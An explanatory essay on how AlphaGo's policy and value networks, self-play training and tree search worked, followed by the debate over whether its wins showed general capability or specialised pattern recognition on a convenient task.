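# Whether AlphaGo Showed General Capability or Specialised Pattern Recognition

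## How AlphaGo worked and what it won

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, developed by DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player at the full-sized game without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Specialists in computer games had expected such a result to take at least another ten years. The program combined neural networks, of the kind that had recently transformed image recognition, with a search through possible continuations of the game. People immediately disagreed about what its success meant for artificial intelligence in general, and much of that disagreement is about which part of the program was responsible for its success.

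### Go and the size of the search

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it (its "liberties"). A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, or "eyes", is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The ko rule forbids a player to recapture a stone immediately if that would restore the previous position. The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules used in AlphaGo's matches, each player then counts their stones on the board and the empty points they surround, and White adds 7.5 points to compensate for moving second.

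In principle, a computer could play perfectly by working through every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. If each position offers about $b$ legal moves and a game lasts about $d$ turns, there are roughly $b^d$ sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper in which DeepMind described AlphaGo, gives $b$ as about 35 and $d$ as about 80 for chess, and $b$ as about 250 and $d$ as about 150 for Go. That makes roughly $10^{123}$ sequences in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go. Many sequences lead to the same position, so there are fewer positions than sequences, but Go still has too many positions to search exhaustively. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) gives the number as $10^{170}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

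Chess is also much too big for exhaustive search, so size alone can't explain why programs took longer to succeed at Go. A program can reduce the search tree in two ways. It can stop after a few moves and estimate who is winning, which makes the tree shallower, or it can consider only a few plausible moves at each turn, which makes the tree narrower. Chess programs had relied heavily on the first method since the 1950s, and that method needs a good estimate.

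Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, estimated a position by adding up the values of about 8,000 features. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that they created or tuned the large majority of these by hand. AlphaGo's developers wrote no such formula, and its networks learned from games how to judge positions. In its match against a professional, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

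Nobody had managed to write the equivalent formula for Go. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen argued that this problem, rather than the number of positions, made Go difficult for computers, in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, a column published in the month of the Seoul match. Strong players say that a position has "good shape", but decades of attempts to turn such judgments into a scoring rule had produced disappointing programs.

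Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, partly solved this problem. Instead of scoring a position by formula, a program could play many fast, partly random games from that position to the end and count who won. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, recalls that MCTS strongly contradicted accepted opinion because it deliberately skipped moves. Researchers brought up on chess assumed that a program must examine every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. MCTS still worked much better in Go, and by the early 2010s it had brought programs to the level of strong amateurs, but they then stopped improving.

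### Neural networks, and two ways to train them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum to the next layer. In most layers of AlphaGo's networks, units replaced negative sums with zero before passing them on. Without this step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. An untrained network has random weights, so its output is useless. In training, a computer feeds the network an input, compares the output with a target, and shifts every weight very slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. It repeats this with further inputs for millions of steps.

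AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which learn small filters during training and apply each one at every point of a grid, such as the pixels of a photograph or the intersections of a Go board. A filter covering 3 × 3 points might output a high number wherever enemy stones occupy all four points next to one of the player's own. Because the filter has the same weights everywhere, what the network learns about this pattern in one corner also applies in the other three. The next layer applies its own filters to the results of the first and so responds to patterns over a wider area. After a dozen layers, a unit's output can depend on the whole board.

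AlphaGo's developers used two ways of supplying the target. Supervised learning uses examples paired with the right answer, such as a Go position and the move an expert played in it. In reinforcement learning, the system acts without being shown the right answer, its actions earn a reward (in Go, a win or a loss at the end of the game), and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind's later paper on AlphaGo's successor, explain why a developer might add reinforcement learning to supervised learning. Expert examples may limit how good a system that copies them can become, whereas a system that learns from its own experience can in principle surpass the experts.

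### The training pipeline

The developers began with a policy network, a network that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. They trained it by supervised learning on about 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go, all from games between strong amateurs. Write $s$ for a position, $a$ for the move that the human chose there, $\sigma$ for the network's weights and $p_\sigma(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the network gives to that move. The update rule is

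$$\Delta\sigma \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

For each weight, the fraction on the right gives the rate at which the logarithm of the human move's probability rises as that weight increases. The rule changes every weight in proportion to this rate, so the network will give the human's move a slightly higher probability next time.

The size of the correction depends on the probabilities the network gave the moves. Suppose a position has only three legal moves, the network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the human played the first. The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With this kind of conversion, the rule raises the first move's score in proportion to 0.8 (1 − 0.2) and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3. If the network had already given the human's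 move a probability of 0.99, the changes would have been tiny.

After about three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, the best version of the network picked the human expert's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen in training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Some of its other choices may also have been good moves, because a position often has several and the expert played only one. Silver and colleagues also found that small gains in accuracy brought large gains in playing strength.

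A network that predicts human moves is still not trying to win. In the second stage the developers copied the trained weights into another network of identical design, with weights $\rho$, and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The variety of opponents kept it from becoming good only at beating its latest self. Each game ended with an outcome $z$ of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and for the position $s_t$ and the move $a_t$ at every turn $t$ the update was

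$$\Delta\rho \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

This is the earlier rule multiplied by the result, $z_t$. If the player won, every move it made in that game becomes more probable. If it lost, the result is negative and every move becomes less probable. The method is crude because it reinforces even the blunders in a won game and discourages even the brilliant moves in a lost one. Over many games, though, good moves turn up more often on the winning side, and the errors roughly cancel. The team ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in one day. On a second run through the pipeline, they replaced $z_t$ with the difference between the actual result and the result predicted from the position, so the network learned little from winning a game it was already expected to win. That gave a further small improvement. The self-play version beat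 the version that only imitated humans in more than 80% of their games.

The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and predicts who will win. What it estimates has an exact definition:

$$v^{p}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,z_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_{t\ldots T}\sim p\,\right]$$

In words, $v^p(s)$ is the average result of all games that start from position $s$ and in which both sides choose their moves according to the policy $p$ until the game ends at turn $T$. Ideally one would like to know the result under perfect play, but no one has a perfect player to learn from. The developers used the self-play policy network as $p$, because it was the strongest policy they had, and hoped that its results would come close enough. With $\theta$ for the weights of the value network, the update was

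$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\,\bigl(z - v_\theta(s)\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error. If the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.8, and the weights change to raise the rating. If the player lost, the error is −1.2, and the weights change by a larger amount to lower the rating.

The team first trained the value network on complete human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network could do well by recognising the game and recalling who had won. Its mean squared error (the average of the squared prediction errors) was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated about 30 million new games by self-play and took just one position from each. To vary the games, they had the imitation network play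 the opening moves up to a random point, the computer make one move completely at random, and the self-play network play the rest. The errors on training and test positions were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234, which means the network was now evaluating positions and no longer relied largely on memorised games.

The last and simplest component is the rollout policy, a fast, weak move-chooser that plays simulated games to the end. It adds up weights for small local patterns, such as the arrangement of stones in the 3 × 3 area around a candidate move, without using a deep network. It matched the human's move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. It could therefore make 1,500 moves, enough for several whole games, in the time the policy network took to choose one.

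### The search

To choose a move in a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position, building a tree of possible continuations. Each branch was a move $a$ from a position $s$, and the program stored three numbers for it. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy network assigned to the move before any search. $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the branch. $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation from those simulations, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Each simulation had four steps.

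**Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree, and at each position it takes the move with the highest sum of $Q$ and a bonus $u$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \bigl(Q(s_t,a) + u(s_t,a)\bigr), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is higher for moves that have led to good results in the search. The bonus is higher for moves to which the policy network gave a high probability, and it shrinks the more often the search visits the move.

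In an invented example with the constant of proportionality set to 1, move A has $Q = 0.52$, $P = 0.5$ and nine visits, so it scores 0.52 + 0.5/10 = 0.57. Move B has $Q = 0.50$, $P = 0.3$ and one visit, so it scores 0.50 + 0.3/2 = 0.65. The simulation goes to B, even though A has the better average result and the higher prior probability from the network, because the program has only one result for B and nine for A, so another visit to B is more informative.

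The formula in the actual program was a little longer. It multiplied the bonus by a constant of 5 and by the square root of the total number of visits to all moves at that position:

$$u(s,a) = 5\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

If A and B were the only two moves, their ten visits in total would give A a bonus of about 0.79 and B a bonus of about 2.37, which is larger than any possible $Q$. So early in a search, the policy network's probabilities largely decided which moves AlphaGo explored. The square root grows more slowly than the visit counts of the moves that the search keeps returning to, however, so in a long search the results in $Q$ become the main influence. A neglected move's bonus also rises slowly while the search visits other moves, so the search never rules out a move for good.

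**Expansion.** The walk eventually reaches a leaf, a position where the tree stops. Once enough simulations have reached that position, the program adds it to the tree. The threshold was set at 40, and the program adjusted it to keep its processors busy. The policy network processes the new position once, and its probabilities become the $P$ values of the new branches. The developers used the network that imitated humans, although the self-play version was the stronger player. The search needs candidate moves to compare, and AlphaGo did better with the human-imitating network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players spread their choices over a range of promising moves, while self-play training had concentrated the other network on a single best move.

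**Evaluation.** The program then judges the leaf position $s_L$ in two independent ways. The value network gives its prediction $v_\theta(s_L)$. Separately, the fast rollout policy plays the game out to the end for both sides, and the result is $z_L$, either +1 or −1. A mixing parameter $\lambda$ combines them:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

AlphaGo played with $\lambda = 0.5$, which weights the value network and the rollout equally. If the value network rates a leaf at 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, then $V$ is 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3. One rollout by a weak player is little evidence, but a frequently visited branch accumulates thousands. The two evaluations also have different faults. The value network estimates how games between strong players would end, and may be wrong about a particular position. A rollout reaches the end of a game and gets an exact score, though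 with poor moves along the way.

**Backup.** The program passes $V$ back up the path that the simulation took. Every branch on the path gains a visit, and its $Q$ becomes the average over all $n$ simulations so far that went through it:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(s,a,i)\,V(s_L^i)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(s,a,i)$ equals 1 if simulation $i$ used that branch and 0 otherwise. In the illustration, suppose the simulation through move B returned 0.30. B now has two visits and an average of 0.40, its bonus has dropped to 0.3/3 = 0.10, and its score is 0.50, so the next simulation goes to A. If the result had been another 0.50, B would have scored 0.60 and the next simulation would have gone through B again.

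When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. This was more reliable than choosing the move with the highest $Q$, because a high average can rest on a few lucky results, whereas a move collects many visits only if it continues to evaluate well as the search goes on. If the most-visited move did not also have the highest $Q$, the program searched for longer. It kept the relevant part of the tree for its next turn, and it resigned when its best estimate fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning. Training and search both scored games only as won or lost, so a win by half a point counted the same as a win by fifty.

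The search can overrule the networks. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a paper on a program in the same family, explains that a move that looks promising may allow a strong reply, while a less obvious one may lead to a better position.

 

### The matches

The developers measured AlphaGo's strength on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Only the difference between two players' ratings matters. A player rated $D$ points higher should win a share $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ of the games, so a player with a 230-point lead should win about 79% of them.

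AlphaGo first played a tournament against the best existing Go programs, including the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen, with about five seconds for each move. Running on a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games. Silver and colleagues then gave the opponents four handicap stones, in effect several free moves at the start. AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. A version that ran on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of their games.

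That larger version played Fan Hui in private in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan was the reigning European champion and a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9. AlphaGo won all five formal games. The two also played five faster, informal games, which by prior agreement did not count, and Fan won two. DeepMind kept the result quiet until the paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2016.

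Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, was a much stronger player than Fan, who was a long way below the world's best. But AlphaGo had also changed by the time it played Lee in March. The new version used an approach similar to the published one, and in a later tournament between programs Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it at 3,739 Elo points, against 3,144 for the version that beat Fan. By the formula above, a gap of 595 points means winning about 97% of games. AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul, which decided the match, lost the fourth, and won the fifth on 15 March for a final score of 4–1. In the second game, professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake.

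Observers disagreed from the start about what AlphaGo showed beyond Go. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) called their methods general purpose and hoped to extend them to problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Some observers took the victory as a sign that machines were acquiring general capability. Others saw pattern recognition on an unusually convenient task, or a general training method that produces systems limited to one narrow task each.

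## The case that AlphaGo was a sign of general capability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had argued for years that machines might overtake human intelligence suddenly and dangerously. On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, he wrote on Facebook that people occasionally asked him what would be a sign that little time remained, and that AlphaGo was one. The Seoul match was still six weeks away, so he had only the *Nature* paper and the 5–0 result to go on. His argument had roughly these steps:

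1. Go is very hard for the search techniques that had worked in chess.
2. Human masters learn to play Go intuitively, and they can do this because the learning algorithm of the human cortex (the brain's outer layer) generalises well.
3. AlphaGo's neural networks now do something similar, and DeepMind had earlier used a single network design to learn many different old computer games.
4. So neural algorithms may be starting to generalise in the way that the cortical algorithm does.
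5. If they are, human intelligence is not that complicated, and current algorithms are already touching on "keystone, foundational aspects" of it.

The last step is about how hard intelligence is to build, which alarmed Yudkowsky more than the Go program did. He did not claim that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would be the final algorithm, so someone could accept all five steps and still expect the first machine with human-level abilities to work quite differently.

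He also said that neither Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov nor robotic cars were such a sign. He didn't explain why, but for Deep Blue a reason follows from the steps. Deep Blue won through fast search and a hand-tuned formula, so its victory was no evidence that machines could learn as people do. Robotic cars are a less obvious case. One critic who worked in machine learning found them more interesting than Go programs, because a car has to cope with the physical world, hardware, laws and economics, and a Go program doesn't.

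Yudkowsky named a similar discontinuous jump in machine programming as the next sign to watch for. He meant that programs would do things people had thought impossibly difficult for AI, but not that they would program at human level.

### DeepMind's claim in 2016

Silver and Hassabis of DeepMind thought the most significant thing about AlphaGo was that it had improved through general machine-learning techniques, by watching and playing games, rather than being an expert system built from hand-written rules. According to MIT Technology Review, Hassabis said these techniques would be useful in his team's effort to develop a general AI, and that Google might first use them in software personal assistants.

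After the Seoul match, DeepMind wrote on the blog of its owner, Google, that the result boded well for other problems because AlphaGo could find solutions that people would not consider. In the same post, DeepMind called the match a small but significant step and said the company was "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. These statements are consistent because DeepMind claimed that its method was general and never suggested that the program that beat Lee could do anything except play Go.

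### Whether the argument proves too much

The announcement also started a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, under the title *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016). One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would have led people to false conclusions in the past. When programs first beat professionals at checkers and chess, people could have said that intelligence was based on searching through many combinations, and that only better rules of thumb were missing. Programs couldn't yet play Go well, but people could have pointed out that Go players use the same cortical algorithm as chess players. The commenter then applied the argument to the time when MCTS programs matched strong amateurs but still lost to professionals, who have the same kind of cortex as amateurs. Both times the optimist would have been wrong, because programs needed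 a new ingredient just to get better at board games.

Another participant replied that Yudkowsky seemed to distinguish AlphaGo from Deep Blue or a self-driving car by its methods, not its results. This answers the checkers and chess cases fairly well. Nobody could have applied Deep Blue's hand-tuned formula to another task, and earlier MCTS programs got much of their judgment from partly random games, whereas AlphaGo's networks learned theirs from examples. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, added that the core of the program resembled DeepMind's Atari system, a single unmodified program that learned dozens of video games from pixels. Step 3 therefore had evidence from more than one kind of task, which was never true of Deep Blue.

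But critics in the discussion pointed to an earlier program that did learn. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, had a neural network that learned to judge positions through self-play until it came close to the best human players. Dice make deep search impractical in backgammon, so most of the steps in Yudkowsky's argument would have applied to TD-Gammon too. AlphaGo came more than twenty years later. A defender could say that TD-Gammon really was an early sign, and that computers were too slow for anyone to follow it up. In that case, though, we can infer very little from such a sign about how much time remains, which was the question Yudkowsky was answering.

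Critics also doubted that the method was new. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* found no genuinely novel insights in AlphaGo's algorithms, only established techniques, superb engineering and fairly standard hardware. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, also calls the components fairly standard and says the new idea was plugging learned networks into the search. If familiar techniques were nearly enough for Go, they were more powerful than most people had thought, which is close to what Yudkowsky concluded. The criticism does more to weaken a second claim in his post, that AlphaGo showed how a new algorithmic insight can produce a sudden jump, in this case a decade ahead of the trend, because that claim depends on counting the combination of networks and search as a real insight.

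Later programs extended AlphaGo's method to other games. As Dean recounts, AlphaZero applied it to chess and shogi, and MuZero extended it to Atari games without needing the rules in advance. These results removed a doubt raised by John Langford in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. He was unsure that the method would extend even to other board games, since Monte Carlo tree search was known to work unusually well in Go. However, all of these tasks still have a score, and the cortex also learns many things that have no score.

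How far should AlphaGo have changed anyone's mind, then? A defender of Yudkowsky in the LessWrong thread asked whether repeated failure at Go, despite lots of effort, would have been evidence that smarter-than-human AI was far away. If it would, then success must be evidence in the other direction. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that current algorithms touch on the foundations of intelligence, and $E$ for a neural program beating a professional. Probability theory requires that

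$$P(H) = P(H\mid E)\,P(E) + P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

The probability of $H$ before the match is a weighted average of its probabilities after a success and after a failure, so if a failure would have lowered it, a success must raise it.

How much the probability of $H$ rises depends on how likely AlphaGo's success would have been if $H$ were false. In an invented example, someone gives $H$ a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the success was twice as likely with $H$ true as with $H$ false, the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability 18%. If it was ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 9 and the probability 53%.

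Yudkowsky's alarm makes sense only if the ratio is nearer the second figure. The commenter who said that the argument proves too much had reasons for a low ratio. DeepMind had used neural networks on a kind of problem they were known to handle well, and board games are a small part of what people can do. People can also learn from a single example or in changing surroundings, and researchers at the time could get neural networks to do this only with massive engineering for each task. The machine-learning researcher who preferred robotic cars said that AlphaGo should shift beliefs about the arrival of human-level AI "very little in a sooner direction".

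Yudkowsky reported that he had already named a neural algorithm playing Go at a level sharply above trend as a warning sign. This counts in his favour because it makes it less likely that he fitted his theory to the news, but he had named the sign in private conversation, where nobody else could check. The appeal to method defends his argument against the comparison with chess. It doesn't justify the move from step 3 to step 4, because learning several games with clear scores is weak evidence of learning in the way the cortex does.

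### Whether shared circuitry implies shared abilities

Yudkowsky said little in support of step 2, the claim about the cortex. A different commenter on LessWrong gave a fuller, more biological argument, saying that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision, which they estimated takes up about a tenth of the cortex, as for most other cognition. The commenter concluded that because machines had gone from superhuman vision to superhuman Go, superhuman performance at everything else was getting near.

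The commenter divided good Go play into two kinds of inference. The first works slowly, over a huge amount of experience, and produces intuition. The cortex does this in people, and deep networks did it in AlphaGo. The second works quickly during a game, on sequences of moves. People do this with a network of brain regions that includes the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, and AlphaGo did it with MCTS. Machines had long been strong at the quick kind. In the commenter's view, lacking the slow kind had held them back, and deep learning was now supplying it.

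The commenter also tried to answer the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people. He or she very roughly estimated that a top professional absorbs between 100,000 and 1 million games in a lifetime of play and study, or 20 to 200 million positions. AlphaGo's human training data contained 160,000 games and 29 million positions. Another participant thought even 100,000 games was too many for a professional, since it would mean 27.4 a day for ten years. The comparison also leaves out most of AlphaGo's experience. Its policy network learned from 1.28 million games of self-play, which is about 256 million positions at the commenter's own figure of 200 moves a game, more than the highest estimate for a professional.

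The main objection was that a laptop also runs a spreadsheet and a video game on the same circuitry, though the two programs may have nothing else in common. Likewise, vision and holiday planning might use similar brain tissue but very different learned programs, and a machine that reproduced one might be no closer to the other. The commenter accepted the comparison and said it illustrated the point, because a key discovery had been that cortical circuitry is universal and not specific to each task.

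That answer concedes too much as it stands. A universal machine can run any program, but somebody still has to find the program. The objector made this point about neural networks, which can in principle carry out any computation. Programs in C can too, but anyone who searches for useful ones by brute force soon gets stuck. The important question is which tasks a learning procedure can master in practice.

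Programmers write a laptop's software one application at a time, whereas a child's brain acquires many of its abilities by learning. If the same tissue learns both to see and to reason, one learning procedure may be enough for both, and its success at two tasks would be evidence about whether it could learn a third.

This version depends on two further claims, and nobody in the discussion established either. The first is that the brain relies mainly on a single learning procedure. One participant cited evidence that it uses several, including reinforcement learning in the basal ganglia and a form of supervised learning in the cerebellum. The second is that AlphaGo's networks learned in a similar way to the brain. They learned by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. An article on the robotics site Robohub described the relationship between backpropagation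 and learning in real brains as still unclear.

The argument's starting point about vision was also weak. The objector said that machines matched people at vision only in very specific tasks with large labelled datasets. The commenter denied having claimed that vision was solved, and argued from scale. The brain's visual system was about 100 times larger than the large vision networks of the day. A five-year-old had seen perhaps 50 million seconds of video, while ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, held about 1 million images. The commenter thought DeepMind could surely build a superhuman vision system if it spent the money. That may be right, but it was a forecast, and the commenter was using it as evidence for another forecast.

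### What its holders have said since

After Lee won the fourth game in Seoul, Yudkowsky described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs". In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without any human games. Yudkowsky (2017) responded that month in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. He wrote that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI", but still thought it was evidence about how general a simple algorithm can be.

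Yudkowsky was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky recalled their long-running debate, Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge of each field and through specialised components that many companies would build and trade. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries. It had one neural network with no handcrafted features, ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and was superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky argued that if a program without general intelligence could advance like this, there was little reason to expect slow, field-by-field progress from programs that had it. He conceded that he would not have predicted AlphaGo himself.

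Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence either way about how complex a broad system must be, and that the relevant evidence would come from systems that are both strong and broad. This seems right about AlphaGo Zero, which was strong at a single game. Yudkowsky has since said that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it takes to start producing systems that generalise, and by how fast they improve with more computing power. This is the evidence Hanson asked for, but it comes from systems other than AlphaGo Zero.

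By the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match in March 2026, DeepMind was making larger claims. Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, together with specialised tools and the world models of Gemini (Google's main AI model), would "prove to be critical for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He also said that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but did not specify which. He called AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He also included AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, among the systems AlphaGo influenced.

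Hassabis runs the company that develops Gemini, so his account of its origins needs some checking. Dean agrees about AlphaProof but doubts that the ideas behind AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve came from AlphaGo, despite the similar names. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed for ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, made a more modest claim, calling AlphaGo an "important precursor" to the boom in language models.

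Hassabis himself described DeepMind's scientific models as highly specialised, and he did not count move 37 as true invention. He wrote that a system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go to meet that standard. The month after the anniversary, he said in an interview, Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), that today's systems are "nowhere near that".

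## The case that AlphaGo was pattern recognition on a convenient task

In the LessWrong discussion of DeepMind's announcement, *[Link] AlphaGo*, one commenter found AlphaGo neither more nor less indicative of near-term AI than Google's success on ImageNet in 2012. The winner that year was actually a University of Toronto team, whose convolutional network beat all its rivals at naming the contents of ImageNet photographs. The commenter argued that both systems learn a mapping. An image network maps a photograph to a label, such as a breed of dog, and AlphaGo's networks map a position to a move or a likely result. This is pattern recognition in the sense of going directly from an input to a learned answer, without working through consequences step by step. The commenter thought that Go had turned out to be a game about patterns and that DeepMind had enough examples to reproduce them.

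The games against Fan Hui seemed to fit this view. Another participant reported that experts who looked at them marvelled at how "book-smart" the program was. It played few surprising moves but could always find the standard one, as expected of a program trained to predict human moves. Move 37 in Seoul, which commentators first took for a mistake, fits less well. AlphaGo also searched, which an image classifier does not, so "pattern recognition" describes its networks better than the whole program.

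The commenter still concluded that, given enough training data, machines could now learn to do any human task better than people. Games provide that data because a program can play against itself. The remaining work, in the commenter's view, was to build networks that could learn from smaller datasets, less suitable data and less well-specified tasks. So someone can regard AlphaGo as plain pattern recognition and still think it very important.

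### Whether enough data would be enough

When others objected, the commenter admitted using the word "sufficient" as protection, since nobody knows how much data a given task needs. This makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because whenever a network fails at something, a defender can say it needed more data. The commenter suggested physics research as a test case and said a machine could do it if someone could generate the training data. But nobody knows what that data would contain.

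One reply was that the world changes. A model of the United States economy can't learn much from the 1950s if the economy no longer works as it did then. If examples arrive at a rate of $r$ a year and stay relevant for $T$ years, a network never has more than about $rT$ relevant examples. For instance, if a government publishes its growth rate four times a year and the economy changes character every twenty years, the limit is about 80. Economists have other data, but those go out of date too. The rules of Go stay the same, so an old game is as good an example as a new one.

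Another participant argued that a system acting in the world must prepare for so many combinations of circumstances that the data it needs would grow exponentially. This objection is weak on its own, because Go has about $10^{170}$ positions and AlphaGo's networks learned to judge new ones from tens of millions of examples. The participant's better point was that good examples and clear feedback cost money in many other tasks, whereas the result of a Go game labels its positions for free.

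A third reply gave theorem proving as a task that would suit AlphaGo's combination of search and learned judgment but had no comparable training data. The data was missing in 2016, but AlphaProof has since learned to prove theorems. A computer can check a formal proof, so a program can generate its own examples, much as it can in Go. The commenter's prediction has therefore been more accurate than the critics expected for tasks with an automatic test. This doesn't help with the economy, because nobody can produce another twenty years of economic data on demand.

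### What makes Go convenient

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, described the kind of task that AlphaGo's successors had mastered. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, limited it to two-player games with full information, no chance, discrete moves and strictly opposed interests. Together with the points made on LessWrong, this gives eight properties, each of which removes a difficulty found in other tasks:

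- The rules are known, so the program does not have to find out by experiment what its actions do.
- Both players see the whole board. A poker player has to infer what cards the others hold, but a Go player has nothing of this kind to infer.
- Chance plays no part. A backgammon program has to distinguish a bad move from an unlucky roll of the dice.
- Moves are discrete. There are at most 361 points to play on, and a network can give each one a probability. A driver can turn a steering wheel by any amount.
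- Games are short, at around 150 moves, so the result arrives soon after the decisions that produced it.
- One side clearly wins. Nobody has to define success, or pay people to judge it.
- The simulator is perfect. A Go board inside a computer works exactly like a wooden one, whereas a robot trained in a simulated kitchen will find that real plates slip differently.
- Self-play is unlimited. The program always has an opponent of about its own strength, and extra games cost only computing time.

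These properties depend on one another. The simulator is perfect because the rules are known and the game involves no hidden information or chance. Together, the simulator and a clear winner make unlimited self-play possible. Losing one property can therefore weaken several. Quanta Magazine (2018) pointed out that real situations, unlike Go, often hide information. A poker program can't simply play out the current position to see who wins, because part of that position is hidden.

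No single property was essential for machine learning, though. TD-Gammon handled dice, and DeepMind's Atari system started without the rules. DeepStack, a successful poker program of 2017, handled hidden cards, although Marcus notes that its designers had to build in a different but related structure. The argument that Go was a convenient task is stronger when Go is compared with tasks that lack most of the eight properties. Some of these tasks are also games. Marcus pointed to Diplomacy, in which players form coalitions and need to understand one another's intentions, and charades, which also requires acting and language.

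*From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay on the history of Go programs, argues the opposite. It says that Go is difficult in many of the same ways as self-driving cars, robotics, digital assistants and theorem proving, which it describes as problems with a vague specification and an enormous number of possible solutions. The comparison holds for the number of solutions and partly for the vagueness, since for decades nobody could write down what makes a position good. But a game of Go ends with an exact score, and a program can learn to judge positions from millions of these results, whereas a digital assistant gets no exact score for planning someone's holiday.

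### Whether Go solved credit assignment for free

The commenter who made the ImageNet comparison also claimed that AlphaGo did not have to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions helped or hurt a result, because Go itself supplies the answer. On this view, even AlphaGo's reinforcement learning was really supervised. Another participant said the problem does not exist in Go and concluded that DeepMind's work contributed nothing to solving AI.

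One good reason to think Go was an easy problem is that a game ends soon and a late win counts as much as an early one. The program can wait until the end and label every position with the result, which produces pairs of inputs and answers much like labelled photographs. If a task goes on indefinitely, or the system has to improve while it acts, the system must learn partly from its own estimates of future reward, which may be wrong.

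A critic of this view replied that the label does not measure how good a particular move was, which depends on how much the move changed the chance of winning. Even a complete list of possible continuations would not be enough without the probability of each. AlphaGo's value network supplied estimates of this kind. The critic agreed that the problem was much simpler in Go than in a more complicated world, but did not agree that it was trivial.

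The participant who had called the problem non-existent then admitted to exaggerating, and meant that DeepMind had not needed an interesting solution. A person who loses may realise that one careless exchange lost them the game and resolve to be more careful in such situations, but AlphaGo's policy training penalised every move in a lost game equally.

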